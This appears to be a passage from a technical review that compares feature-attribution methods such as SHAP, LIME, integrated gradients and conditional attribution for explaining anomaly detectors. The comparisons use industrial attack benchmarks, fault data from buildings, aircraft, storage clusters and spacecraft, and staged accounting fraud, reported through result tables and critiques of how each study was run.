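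The type of component made a larger difference. These are the AvgRanks for the CNN over all 156 manipulations, with the window beginning at the start of the attack:

| Method | Sensors | Continuous actuators | Categorical actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Saliency map | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

A continuous actuator, such as a valve that can be 40% open, can take any value in a range, while a categorical one is either on or off. Raw errors found manipulated sensors about as well as SHAP did but were poor at finding actuators. One likely reason is that attackers usually hold the component they attack at a constant value. After 50 identical readings, the network tends to predict another, so the error on the actuator shrinks while the errors on everything it controls grow.

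No attribution method did well on categorical actuators. Fung and colleagues suspect this is because the methods treat on and off as points on a continuous scale.

However, the component types came from different plants. According to *ShaTS*, a 2025 study of the same water data, the 19 actuators that change state in SWaT are all categorical. The continuous actuators must therefore come from WADI, with at most 8 manipulations, and the chemical simulator, with up to 33. The excellent scores for continuous actuators may be partly due to the simulator's clean responses and to the size of the simulated changes, which were all at least two standard deviations.

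### Combining raw errors with attributions

Raw errors and attribution methods failed in different cases, so Fung and colleagues combined them. For each sensor, they scaled the raw error, the saliency map and LEMNA's attribution to a common range and added them. For each actuator, they multiplied the saliency map and LEMNA's attribution by a weight β before adding them.

Suppose the three scaled scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a sensor and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 for an actuator. Without the weight, the sensor's total is 1.0 and the actuator's is 0.8, so the sensor ranks first. With β = 2.5 applied to the actuator's second and third scores, its total becomes 0.2 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.7 and it ranks first.

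The combination had a lower AvgRank than any single method at most time steps, including when the window followed the alarm rather than the start of the attack. It worked best with β = 2.5 and attributions computed 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. This result is more practical than LEMNA's top ranking because it doesn't require knowing when the attack began. Fung and colleagues chose β on the same attacks they used for scoring. The best values were between 1.5 and 3.25 for all three datasets, which makes a lucky choice less likely, but a test on held-out attacks would have been stronger evidence.

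### Why LIME dropped out

LIME does not appear in these results because Fung and colleagues eliminated it in a preliminary test. They took a window of normal data, recorded the network's prediction and treated it as the true next reading, so the error was zero. Then they shifted one input feature by two standard deviations and ran the network again. The shifted feature was the only source of error, so a correct attribution had to rank it first. They repeated this for every feature, network and dataset.

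The saliency map, SHAP and LEMNA did best. For the CNN on SWaT, the saliency map and SHAP each gave the shifted feature an average rank of 2.6, compared with 3.8 for LEMNA and 16.4 for raw errors. Fung and colleagues attribute LIME's weaker results to its linear approximation, which may miss interactions between components.

The test is a flawed way to choose methods for real attacks. In a real attack, a manipulated sensor's current reading is false, and the gap between that reading and the prediction is the most useful information in the raw errors. The test removes this information by leaving the current reading at its old value. Raw errors did much worse than SHAP in the test but better than SHAP at the moment of a real alarm. The test may also have given a misleading result for LIME.

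Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, did try LIME on the real attacks. They explained an LSTM's alarms on SWaT and WADI and averaged the attributions over the 50 time steps after each alarm. They also introduced a method of their own, a factorization machine, which adds a term for every pair of features to a linear model like LIME's. For WADI, the results cover only attacks on a single component:

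| Method | SWaT, AvgRank | SWaT, top 5 | WADI, AvgRank | WADI, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.291 | 21% | 0.154 | 71% |
| LEMNA | 0.302 | 20% | 0.117 | 70% |
| Factorization machine | 0.338 | 18% | 0.122 | 56% |
| LIME | 0.359 | 10% | 0.366 | 0% |

LIME never ranked the right component first in either plant. On SWaT, it put the right component in the top five 10% of the time, about what random guessing among 51 components would achieve. These results support the decision to drop LIME. It had a better AvgRank than SHAP on the SWaT attacks that changed several components (0.171 against 0.189), but the detector caught only eight of those attacks, too few to draw a firm conclusion.

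SHAP and LEMNA scored far better on WADI than on SWaT, even though the two water systems are related. A method's score on one plant is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another.

### Treating a sensor's readings as one player

A network that uses a window of readings has many more inputs than the plant has components. Fung and colleagues computed an attribution for each reading and then added up the attributions of each component. *ShaTS* instead groups the readings before computing Shapley values. It treats each component as a single player, so all of that component's readings in the window join or leave a coalition together.

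The SWaT experiment in *ShaTS* used windows of ten time steps with 69 values each, because every state of a valve or pump had its own 0/1 field. Ordinary Kernel SHAP therefore estimated 690 attributions per window, while the grouped version estimated only 44, one for each component whose value ever changed. A coarser version estimated one attribution for each of the plant's six treatment stages.

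The detector caught 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. The researchers averaged each component's share of the attribution over the whole attack and checked whether the top-ranked one was among those attacked:

| What the top rank had to identify | Grouped Shapley values | Kernel SHAP, added up afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An attacked component | 14 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| An attacked treatment stage | 19 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

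The paper's list of individual attacks gives 13 and 5 for the components instead of 14 and 6, but this does not change the conclusion. In the attack on sensor AIT504, grouping gave that sensor 92% of the attribution. Kernel SHAP gave it 17.8%, just behind another sensor at 17.9%.

A concentrated attribution can still be wrong. In two attacks that involved pump P101, the grouped method assigned 88% and 92% of the attribution to P102, another pump in the same treatment stage. An operator relying on these results would have gone to the right part of the plant but confidently blamed the wrong pump.

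Some of the grouped method's lead may come from extra computation rather than from the grouping. Kernel SHAP used 3,428 coalitions for all 690 attributions together, while the grouped method used up to 880 for each of its 44. A comparison with equal numbers of coalitions would have separated the two effects.

The detector also differs from those in the other studies because it is a classifier trained on labelled attacks. The researchers cut the recording into short segments and used part of each for training and part for testing, so seconds of the same attack could end up in both. The detector can then learn what these particular attacks look like, and explanations of it may be unusually accurate.

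### Comparing an anomaly with similar normal states

Noorchenarboo and Grolinger found that reference data similar to the anomaly gave steadier explanations, but they had no labels to check whether these were more correct. SWaT has such labels. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, used them to test a related idea:

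1. To judge one component, ignore its readings and look at those of all the others in the anomalous window.
2. Find the three normal windows in which the other components behaved most similarly.
3. Replace the component's readings with those from each of the three windows and run the detector again.
4. Report the average drop in the anomaly score as the component's attribution.

The method replaces only one component at a time, so its result is not a Shapley value. Mishra and colleagues first compress each window because distances between windows with thousands of values are unreliable. One version uses a variational autoencoder, which reduces each window to eight numbers. The other uses UMAP, which reduces each window to ten numbers while keeping similar windows close together.

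In the three-pipe example, normal data satisfy *x₃* = *x₁* + *x₂*, with *x₁* and *x₂* between 0 and 1. The anomalous record is (0.5, 0.5, 2), with an anomaly score of 1. Suppose for simplicity that the method uses only the nearest normal record and ordinary distance. To judge *x₃*, it finds a normal record with *x₁* = *x₂* = 0.5, in which *x₃* is 1. Inserting that value lowers the score to 0, so *x₃* gets an attribution of 1.

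To compute the attribution for *x₁*, the method needs a normal record with *x₂* near 0.5 and *x₃* near 2. None matches exactly, because *x₁* would have to be 1.5. The closest is (1, 0.75, 1.75), and inserting its *x₁* gives (1, 0.5, 2), which has a score of 0.25. The attribution to *x₁* is therefore 0.75, and by symmetry *x₂* gets the same. The method ranks *x₃* first because no normal flow in either of the other pipes alone could account for a total of 2. This ranking would be wrong if the record had been (1, 1, 2) before a fault halved the first two readings.

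On SWaT, Mishra and colleagues measured recall for lists of three, five and ten components:

| Method | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.138 |
| Grouped Shapley values (ShaTS) | 0.393 | 0.513 | 0.601 |
| Conditional attribution, UMAP | 0.481 | 0.523 | 0.638 |
| Conditional attribution, autoencoder | 0.537 | 0.601 | 0.694 |
| Random order of 51 components | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.196 |

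The last row follows from the number of components. Kernel SHAP did no better than chance, and it did worse for the top ten. SHAP did much better in the two other studies that ran it on SWaT attacks with networks trained only on normal data. In the study by Avdalović and colleagues, for example, it put about twice as many correct answers in the top five as chance would. Because Kernel SHAP was a weak baseline here, the lead over grouped Shapley values is more informative than the lead over Kernel SHAP.

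Conditional attribution kept its lead over grouped Shapley values with all five types of network that Mishra and colleagues tried, each trained only on normal data. Top-3 recall was 0.40 to 0.57 for the two versions of conditional attribution and 0.33 to 0.48 for grouped Shapley values. Grouped Shapley values were still far better than chance, so they can work without a detector trained on labelled attacks.

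Results varied widely between attacks, which the average does not show. The autoencoder version ranked every attacked component in its top three for 17 of 36 attacks, only some of them for 5, and none for 14. Replacing one component at a time may partly explain the misses when attackers change several, because restoring only one can leave the score high.

Top-3 recall for the autoencoder version also fell as the window got longer, from 0.592 with 5 time steps to 0.537 with 50 and 0.287 with 200. A long window mixes the start of the attack with earlier normal data or later side effects. Mishra and colleagues used 50 steps for their main results.

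A direct measure of timing combines two numbers for each attack. The first is the share of the attack remaining when an attacked component first enters the top three, and the second is the share of the attack it spends there. A sensor that first appears a fifth of the way in and stays for 40% of the attack gets 0.8 and 0.4. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either number is low. In this example it is 0.53. On SWaT, conditional attribution averaged 0.50, grouped Shapley values 0.42 and Kernel SHAP 0.06.

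Conditional attribution and grouped Shapley values each took about 22 seconds to explain one window, in a plant that logs a new reading every second. *ShaTS* reported less than one second in most settings, but with different hardware and mostly shorter windows. A 22-second delay is acceptable for an investigation after the alarm, and Fung and colleagues found that attributions were best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm.

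Mishra and colleagues also applied the method to a blast furnace with more than 100 sensors, working with Paul Wurth, the engineering company that employs one of them. Process engineers there judged that it found the right group of sensors in nearly all the anomalies they reviewed. They gave no count, and they assessed the method's heatmaps instead of first marking the causes themselves, so their agreement may partly reflect how plausible the heatmaps looked.

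Neither Mishra and colleagues nor Avdalović and colleagues compared their methods with raw-error ranking, although both used detectors that predict or reconstruct the readings and therefore give an error for every component without extra computation. The five-point and ten-point lists in the 2024 study can't replace that comparison because they cover other plants and other moments in the attack. Whether conditional attribution would outperform raw errors on SWaT remains untested.

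## Labelled faults in buildings, aircraft and other machines

Engineers who attack a test plant can log which valve they moved, but when a fuel pump fails in flight, somebody has to decide afterwards which readings revealed the fault. In *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, Sipple and Youssef (2022) had technicians do this for two faults and compared three attribution methods with the technicians' labels. Integrated gradients, which follows the detector's slope from a normal record to the anomaly, came closest, ahead of SHAP and LIME. On both faults, an explanation that blamed no feature would have scored better than SHAP or LIME.

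### Two faults and their labels

The building fault was an intermittently failing temperature sensor in a device that ventilates and heats part of an office with an air damper and a hot water valve. During business hours, the airflow was far above its target, the valve stayed almost fully open, and the room was below its target temperature. The data contain 406 anomalous records with 12 features each.

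The aircraft fault was a partial failure of the fuel pump in a small plane. Fuel pressure, normally 50 to 80 psi, rose to between 80 and 120 psi. The flight recorder provided 448 anomalous records with 16 features.

Expert technicians picked the features that mattered for diagnosing each fault. They found it impractical to say how much each one mattered, so Sipple and Youssef divided the blame equally. If the technicians picked two features, each received 0.5 and all the others received 0.

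The attribution error is the average absolute difference between the explanation and this label over all features. Suppose the label is 1 for fuel pressure and 0 for every other feature, and an explanation gives 0.6 to fuel pressure and 0.4 to oil temperature. Both values are off by 0.4, so with 16 features the error is 0.8/16 = 5%.

### Integrated gradients

*Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (Sipple, 2020) introduced the detector, a neural network that learns to tell observed records from artificial ones. Each artificial value is drawn at random from a range slightly wider than the one observed for that feature. The network outputs a score from 0 (anomalous) to 1 (normal). It needs no fault labels, and by 2020 it was monitoring more than 15,000 climate-control devices and power meters in 145 Californian office buildings.

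Integrated gradients explains the change in a model's output *F* between a reference record *x′* and the record *x*. The attribution to feature *i* is

IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*xᵢ* (*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) dα.

The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to feature *i* along the straight line from *x′* to *x*. Multiplying it by the change in the feature gives the feature's share, and the shares sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*).

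In the three-pipe example, the score was (*x₃* − *x₁* − *x₂*)² and the anomaly was (0.5, 0.5, 2). If integrated gradients starts from the normal record (1, 1, 2), the score's average slope in *x₁* is −1 and *x₁* changes by −0.5, so *x₁* gets 0.5. *x₂* also gets 0.5, and *x₃* gets 0 because it doesn't change. SHAP gave the same answer for this reference. The two methods agree here for any single normal reference, so integrated gradients depends on the reference as much as SHAP does.

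Sipple and Youssef chose the reference by grouping the most normal training records into clusters, sampling a few from each, and taking the one nearest to the anomaly. The clusters matter because a device that alternates between heating and cooling has more than one normal state. When two references from different clusters are equally near, one can attribute the anomaly entirely to the first feature and the other entirely to the second. Sipple and Youssef accept both explanations as valid. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single straight line with sampled paths towards normal data, but its method also needs a causal graph of the system.

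Idé and Abe (2023) argue in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* that integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME cannot explain why an observation differs from a prediction. If a model predicts 0 for a building's energy use, these methods give the same attributions for the prediction minus the reading whether the meter reads 1 or −1, because the reading is a constant in that difference and does not affect its slopes. This objection does not apply to Sipple's detector, whose output already measures how anomalous the whole record is.

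### Attribution errors

The table gives the mean error and standard deviation in percent. The last column follows from the formula, since an all-zero explanation differs from the label by a total of 1.

| Fault | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME | No feature blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel pump | 6.0 ± 1.9 | 7.4 ± 2.8 | 12.8 ± 0.2 | 6.3 |
| Building temperature sensor | 7.5 ± 2.8 | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 13.8 ± 0.1 | 8.3 |

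Integrated gradients had significantly lower errors than the other two methods on both faults. The significance test treats the hundreds of records for each fault as independent, although they came from one device or one aircraft and are close to repeated measurements of a single case.

The empty explanation does so well because the measure counts misplaced attribution twice, once as missing from the right feature and once as added to a wrong one. An explanation that gave fuel pressure 0.3 and spread 0.7 thinly over the other 15 features would rank the right feature first in every record, but its error would be 8.8%, higher than that of the empty explanation.

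The errors are easier to interpret as shares of blame, assuming each explanation's attributions are positive and sum to 1. On that assumption, about half of the blame assigned by integrated gradients matched the technicians' for both faults. The match for SHAP was 41% for the aircraft and 21% for the building, and for LIME it was 17% for the building. If the technicians picked three of the building's 12 features, equal blame for all 12 would have matched 25%.

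### Why LIME's errors were larger

Sipple and Youssef suggest that the detector's slope near an anomaly is often very small and noisy, which makes LIME's local approximation unstable. Integrated gradients avoids this by using the slope along the whole path between the anomaly and a normal point.

The flat slope at 110 psi is plausible. Suppose the detector's output depends only on fuel pressure and falls along an S-shaped curve, from 0.98 at 65 psi through 0.5 at 85 psi to 0.007 at 110 psi. At 110 psi, lowering the pressure by 1 psi raises the output by only 0.0015. Integrated gradients follows the path from 65 to 110 psi, which includes the entire fall, so it attributes a change of about 0.97 to fuel pressure.

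However, a flat slope alone would give LIME weights near zero, and its error would be close to the 6.3% of an empty explanation. An error of 12.8% over 16 features means that LIME's weights differed from the label by a total of 2.05. The label's weights sum to 1, so the absolute values of LIME's weights must have added up to at least 1.05. A flat slope can therefore account for the error only if the weights were rescaled after LIME computed them, which would have magnified the noise. The total difference also exceeds 2, the maximum possible under Sipple and Youssef's definition of blame as positive numbers that sum to at most 1, so LIME's weights did not meet that definition.

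LIME's errors also varied less from record to record than those of the other methods, so it was consistently wrong. SHAP, which replaces whole values and does not use slopes, did almost as badly on the building fault. The reference data may matter more there. Integrated gradients compared each anomaly with its nearest normal record, while SHAP's reference was not tailored to the anomaly. Takeishi and Kawahara found that SHAP improved greatly when they switched its reference data to the nearest neighbours. Giving SHAP the same reference as integrated gradients would have shown how much of integrated gradients' lead came from the method itself. Applying LIME to the logarithm of the odds, which does not flatten out, would have tested whether flat slopes caused its errors.

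### Do the labels suit the method?

The technicians' labels and integrated gradients use slightly different criteria. A technician picks the readings that help to diagnose a fault, and a normal reading can help. A normal water temperature, for example, rules out the boiler as the cause. Integrated gradients, however, gives zero to any feature whose value equals the reference value.

Equal weights can also favour methods that use a nearby reference. Suppose a room is at 17 °C and its target is 21 °C, and in normal records the two are equal. The nearest normal record has both at 19 °C, so the method assigns equal blame to the room temperature and the target. It gets a perfect score if the technicians picked both, and a 50% match if they picked only the room temperature. Sipple and Youssef do not report how many technicians labelled each fault or how well they agreed.

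A fixed label also fits badly when a fault develops over time. In another building, the hot water supply failed at 11:40. At 11:54 the method attributed 74% of the anomaly to the heating valve, which was fully open instead of half open. Half an hour later it attributed 43% to the valve and 41% to the airflow. Both the valve and airflow readings were responses to the cold water, and each explanation was reasonable at the time.

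Repair records provide better evidence because they show what was wrong. For 53 repaired devices, technicians recorded the part they had replaced or reconfigured, and the attributions included at least one feature related to that part in 51 cases. The two exceptions were devices repaired long after the fault began. The test is lenient, because if three of 12 features relate to the part, an explanation that names three at random succeeds 62% of the time. The result is still well above chance, but there are no figures for SHAP or LIME on the same repairs.

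### Faults in storage clusters

In SHAD, the storage benchmark of October 2026, engineers caused the faults themselves, so no technician had to judge them afterwards. Stanzione and colleagues ran the same workload for 18 hours at a time and took readings every minute. Of the 215 recordings, 83 are normal. In the others, the engineers disabled disks, servers or storage processes, alone, together or in sequence, or gradually slowed a server's network.

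They compared 18 detectors and took three of the best: a convolutional network that forecasts the signals (CNN), a network that reconstructs them (OmniAnomaly) and a method that groups stretches of a recording into clusters and measures how far each stretch lies from the centre of its own cluster (KMeansAD). They then ranked the 171 signals by their contribution to each detector's score. The measure, NDCG, gives more credit to correct signals near the top and is 1 for a perfect ranking:

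| Fault | Labelled signals | CNN | KMeansAD | OmniAnomaly | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disk | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Several disks at once | 12 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| One server cut off | 47 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Server network slowed down | 47 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Storage processes on one server | 47 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Storage processes on several servers | 101 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

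The detectors' rankings were about as good as a random order. The scores in the last row are higher only because there are more correct signals.

Stanzione and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, so the result concerns only the detectors' own per-feature scores. At the water plants, the same kind of ranking had beaten SHAP at the moment of the alarm. The labels may explain part of the difference. When a disk fails, only its four signals count as correct, but the system starts rebuilding the lost data elsewhere, and that activity may cause larger errors than the failed disk. When a process is killed, all 47 of its server's signals are labelled, including those of disks that kept working, so an explanation that named only the few signals the process affected would get little credit for being precise.

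Mishra and colleagues included SHAP in a test on a cloud computing system. Their method, conditional attribution, compares an anomaly with similar normal states. It had a top-3 recall of about 0.95, against 0.92 for grouped Shapley values and 0.31 for Kernel SHAP. All eight methods had a perfect top-10 recall, which suggests that there were only ten candidates to rank. If so, a random order would have a top-3 recall of 0.30 and a top-5 recall of 0.50, and Kernel SHAP, with 0.31 and 0.47, did about as well as chance.

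### A classifier trained on spacecraft faults

A detector trained on labelled faults learns which readings separated those faults from normal operation. This can make it easier for its explanations to point to the right part, but only for the kinds of fault in the training data. Narayan and Martin, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, tested LIME and SHAP on detectors trained this way. They simulated a spacecraft with six thrusters and three reaction wheels, which turn the craft by spinning, and weakened one wheel or the thrusters on one axis for part of each flight. They treated the commanded and actual force or torque on the faulty axis as the correct features.

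For each test flight they trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on 15 simulated flights. They had it turn to a set direction or approach another spacecraft, and the approaches started either from the same position as in training or from a random one:

| Task | LIME, correct feature first | SHAP, correct feature first | LIME, in top 3 | SHAP, in top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
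| Turning | 45% | 41% | not given | not given |
| Approach, same start | 36% | 49% | 73% | 82% |
| Approach, random start | 27% | 32% | 60% | 64% |

The approach tasks had from 0 to 19 irrelevant features. If two of 12 features are correct, a random ranking puts at least one of them in the top three 45% of the time, so the figures for random starts are less impressive than they look.

The setup also made the task easier than real fault-finding. All 15 training flights had the same type of fault on the same axis as the test flight, so the forest had only one kind of fault to learn, whereas an operator does not know in advance which part will fail. Narayan and Martin also explained only correct detections, leaving out the false alarms that an explanation should help operators dismiss.

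The explanations were generally better when the forest detected faults well. For the easiest approaches from a familiar start, the forest had an F1 score of 0.83 and SHAP's attributions had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. For the hardest approaches from random starts, the F1 score was 0.23 and the similarity was 0.50. SHAP's scores followed the forest's performance more closely than LIME's did, which Narayan and Martin take as a sign that SHAP is more faithful. They may be right, since a faithful explanation of a poor classifier should look wrong, but they compared the attributions only with the simulated fault and did not measure what the forest relied on.

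### SHAP against a simpler method for trees

*Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues, 2020) compares TreeExplainer, the version of SHAP for tree models, with TreeInterpreter. Both explain a random forest trained to predict how long database queries take, so the labels are running times instead of faults. TreeInterpreter follows a record down each tree and credits the feature at each split with the resulting change in the average prediction. It considers only the order of features in the tree, while SHAP averages over all orders.

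To explain why one run of a query was slower than another, they subtracted the two runs' attributions and checked whether the largest difference belonged to the setting that had changed. They used pairs of runs that differed in one of three database settings, and also changed a setting in the data themselves and ran the forest again:

| Test | SHAP, top 1 | TreeInterpreter, top 1 | SHAP, top 3 | TreeInterpreter, top 3 |
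|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of recorded runs | 64% | 76% | 88% | 96% |
| Settings changed by the researchers | 61% | 82% | 86% | 97% |

Because only one input differs, it must be the reason for any difference between the two predictions, which makes the test an unusually clean check of faithfulness. SHAP can still fail it because Shapley values split the effect of an interaction among the features involved. Suppose a query is slow only if settings A and B are both on, and all four combinations are equally common. Switching A off makes the query fast, but subtracting one prediction's Shapley values from the other's attributes only 75% of the change to A and 25% to B, which stayed on. With many interacting features, an unchanged one could receive the largest share. In the recorded pairs, SHAP consistently favoured the index-type setting over the other two.

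SHAP also took 3.44 seconds per record, about 60 times as long as TreeInterpreter, which took 0.058. For comparing two runs of the same job with a random forest, TreeInterpreter, the simpler method, was faster and more accurate. The study does not show whether the same holds for an isolation forest, whose trees choose their splits at random.

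## Simulated fraud in company accounts

Evidence of employee fraud is often in a company's accounts, but companies rarely publish them, and fraudsters have reason to hide which entries are false. Computer scientists at the University of Würzburg therefore staged frauds in a simulated company and provided expert labels for the features that revealed each one. They used these records to test LIME, SHAP and several methods based on a neural network's gradients. The choice of reference data, which SHAP substitutes for absent features, affected the results far more than the choice between LIME and SHAP.

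### A game played in real accounting software

Most medium-sized and large companies record purchases, payments, stock and sales in a single enterprise resource planning (ERP) system. In *Open ERP System Data For Occupational Fraud Detection* (2022), Tritscher, Gwinner and colleagues produced such records with ERPsim, a game in which up to five players run a manufacturing company inside real SAP software. The game simulates the market and deliveries. The players decide what to buy, make and charge, and the software creates the same documents as it would in a real firm.

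One player acted as the fraudster, followed an auditing expert's instructions and committed at most two frauds per simulated month. Two groups of five played five financial years in all, three of them with fraud. The researchers chose 12 types of fraud with the help of auditing experts, including these:

| Fraud | What the fraudster does | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Kickback | Raises a purchase price so that the supplier can share the gain | The amount is too high for the quantity |
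| Theft through a manual order | Releases a purchase order by hand and changes it afterwards | Values that are normally present are missing |
| Theft disguised as waste | Books part of a delivery as scrap | A scrap booking |
| Deliberate overbuying | Inflates the sales plan to harm the company | Extreme values in purchase orders |

The second group also booked small amounts of genuine scrap and ran sales promotions, so a scrap booking or a discount was not suspicious in itself.

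Tritscher and colleagues then joined the accounting tables into one and labelled every record that belonged to a fraud. In each one, they marked all features whose unusual entries hinted at the fraud. The marks therefore cover what an auditor could notice in the accounts, which may differ from what the fraudster changed. For example, a kickback begins with a price on a purchase order, but the marks are on the resulting accounting records.

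The study left out 16 of the 43 staged frauds, namely those in the sales department and thefts through a changed delivery address, because they look like normal business in the accounting table. This is fair to the explanation methods, which can't find a trace that isn't in the data, but auditors have to deal with such frauds too.

### A good detector with erratic decisions

In 2022 the group tuned several detectors on these data, explained their alerts with SHAP and assessed both detection and explanations. Some detectors did well on both, but good detection did not guarantee good explanations. The best detector was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal records and flags those outside it. Because its decisions were erratic, Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023) instead explained the second-best detector, an autoencoder, in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly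 detection*, a review with its own experiments.

High detection performance only means that fraudulent records tend to score higher than honest ones. The detector may still flag a record for an irrelevant reason, as with the invoice entered near midnight, and a faithful explanation will then show that reason. SHAP may also misrepresent how the detector reached its score. Either problem can cause a poor match with the expert marks, and the comparison doesn't show which one is responsible.

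Zafar and Wu estimate that more than 80% of studies on explainable fraud detection report prediction performance instead of testing the explanations, as cited in *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), a study of financial fraud detection.

### Four kinds of reference data

For the 2023 review, the researchers trained the autoencoder on 32,337 normal records from one year of the game and explained 86 fraudulent records from another year, played by the same group. They picked the year in which the autoencoder detected fraud best, so that detection errors would not obscure the explanations. One fraud can create many records, and the 86 records come from only 11 frauds, so the results rest on fewer independent cases than records.

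Neither LIME nor SHAP was clearly better. With default settings, LIME had a ROC-AUC of 0.76 and SHAP 0.74. ROC-AUC here is the probability that a marked feature gets a larger attribution than an unmarked one. SHAP was slightly ahead on cosine similarity, which compares the whole list of attributions with the marks, at 0.32 against 0.29.

Random attributions scored 0.23 instead of the expected 0.5. One possible reason is that a categorical field, such as the account, takes up many 0/1 columns. If the researchers added up the random numbers in those columns, categorical fields would rank above the amounts and quantities that experts often mark. Random numbers multiplied by the record's values scored 0.52 and are probably the fairer baseline.

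Next, they varied the reference data for SHAP and for integrated gradients. They also ran both methods on photographs of wire mesh with marked defects, using a different detector:

| Reference data | Fraud, SHAP | Fraud, integrated gradients | Wire mesh, SHAP | Wire mesh, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of the training data | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Zeros | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
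| Nearest normal record | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Optimised for each anomaly | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.96 |

The last row uses the method of Takeishi and Kawahara, which searches near the anomaly for values that lower its score. On the fraud data, the gap between SHAP's best and worst references was 0.33, compared with 0.01 between LIME and SHAP.

Zeros probably did well as the reference because many fields in the accounting table are empty. If an empty field is stored as 0, it equals its reference and gets no attribution, which leaves more for the filled fields. However, SHAP could then never attribute an alert to a field that should have been filled, so its explanations would miss the trace of thefts through manual orders, which is a missing value.

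The same effect may explain why a much simpler method did well. Attributions based only on the slope of the anomaly score scored 0.50, but multiplying the slope by the feature's value raised this to 0.88, almost as high as SHAP with optimised references. The multiplication also gives every zero field an attribution of zero.

The poor result for the nearest normal record contradicts Takeishi and Kawahara, who found that nearest neighbours improved SHAP considerably. But they created their anomalies by altering one feature of a normal record, so a close neighbour probably resembled the record before the change. A staged fraud has no such original, and its nearest normal record may contain the same suspicious entry, in which case SHAP attributes nothing to that entry. With the nearest normal record as the reference, cosine similarity averaged 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the explanations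 matched the marks far better for some records than for others.

The problem with replacement values is easier to see in the photographs. One shows a wire mesh with bent wires. Covering the defects with average pixel values leaves patches that look nothing like mesh, so the detector may still flag the image as anomalous. Copying the same area from the most similar normal photograph leaves wires that don't meet at the edges of the copied patch.

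Optimised references avoid visible patches, but the reference images looked identical to the faulty photograph, including the bent wires. The search had found tiny pixel changes that made the detector accept the image. Integrated gradients attributes the detector's score only to pixels that differ from the reference, and these were near the defects, which may be why the method scored 0.96. The attributions are in the right place, but they don't describe how a bent wire differs from a straight one. The same search could produce an invoice that the autoencoder accepts but an auditor would reject.

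Changing one more setting raised the score for layerwise relevance propagation from 0.65 to 0.88. This method passes the anomaly score back through the network's layers to the inputs. An autoencoder's anomaly score compares the record with its rebuilt version, and the standard variant of the method treats the record as a constant in that comparison. The higher-scoring variant lets the record itself count as well. As in the pipe example, leaving out the record's own value hides the surprising entry.

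In 2023, the Würzburg group also applied SHAP to several network intrusion detectors, varying the replacement data and assessing detection and explanations together. They found that SHAP could provide high-quality explanations there. *Generative Inpainting for Shapley-Value-Based Anomaly Explanation* (Tritscher, Lissmann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on network traffic, uses diffusion models, which can generate replacement values that fit the rest of the record. This is a promising way to avoid both the mismatched patches and the references that only fool the detector.

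Earlier work on financial fraud had met the same difficulty. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021) explained transactions using reference data that was either all normal or all fraudulent. Most of the models were sensitive to this choice, and the researchers found no obvious reference point for fraud.

### RESHAPE and explanations by field

An auditor reads an accounting record field by field, but a neural network needs a separate 0/1 column for every possible account, user or document type. *RESHAPE* (Müller, Schreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses artificial accounting records whose nine fields become 704 columns, and payments by the city of Philadelphia whose 11 fields become 8,565. The method of Antwarg and colleagues explains each reconstructed column separately, which gives an auditor far too many explanations. Explaining the total reconstruction error gives a single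 explanation, but it doesn't show which field the network reconstructed badly.

RESHAPE works at the level between them:

1. Add up the reconstruction errors of all the columns that belong to a field, and rank the fields by this sum.
2. For each of the top fields, use SHAP to explain its error.
3. List the fields that increased the error and those that reduced it.

Müller and colleagues also proposed a framework for testing explanations in audits on fidelity, stability and robustness. Fidelity is whether an explanation ranks the known cause highly and whether correcting the top-ranked fields lowers the anomaly score. Stability is how little the ranking changes between runs, which matters because audit procedures must be reproducible. Robustness is how low the explanation ranks an uninformative field.

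To test fidelity, Müller and colleagues first generated records of 20 yes/no variables, some of which followed logical rules, and then broke the rules. The first three rows below give the mean reciprocal rank for a broken AND rule with two inputs and one output. The next two rows cover accounting records and payments with one planted value. They give the area under a curve that plots, for every *n*, the share of cases with the planted field in the top *n*. The last two rows give the mean reciprocal rank of an uninformative field, where lower is better.

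| Test | Random order | One column at a time | Total error | RESHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any variable in the rule | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Inputs of the rule | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Output of the rule | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Planted value, accounting | 4.11 | 2.94 | 5.25 | 6.61 |
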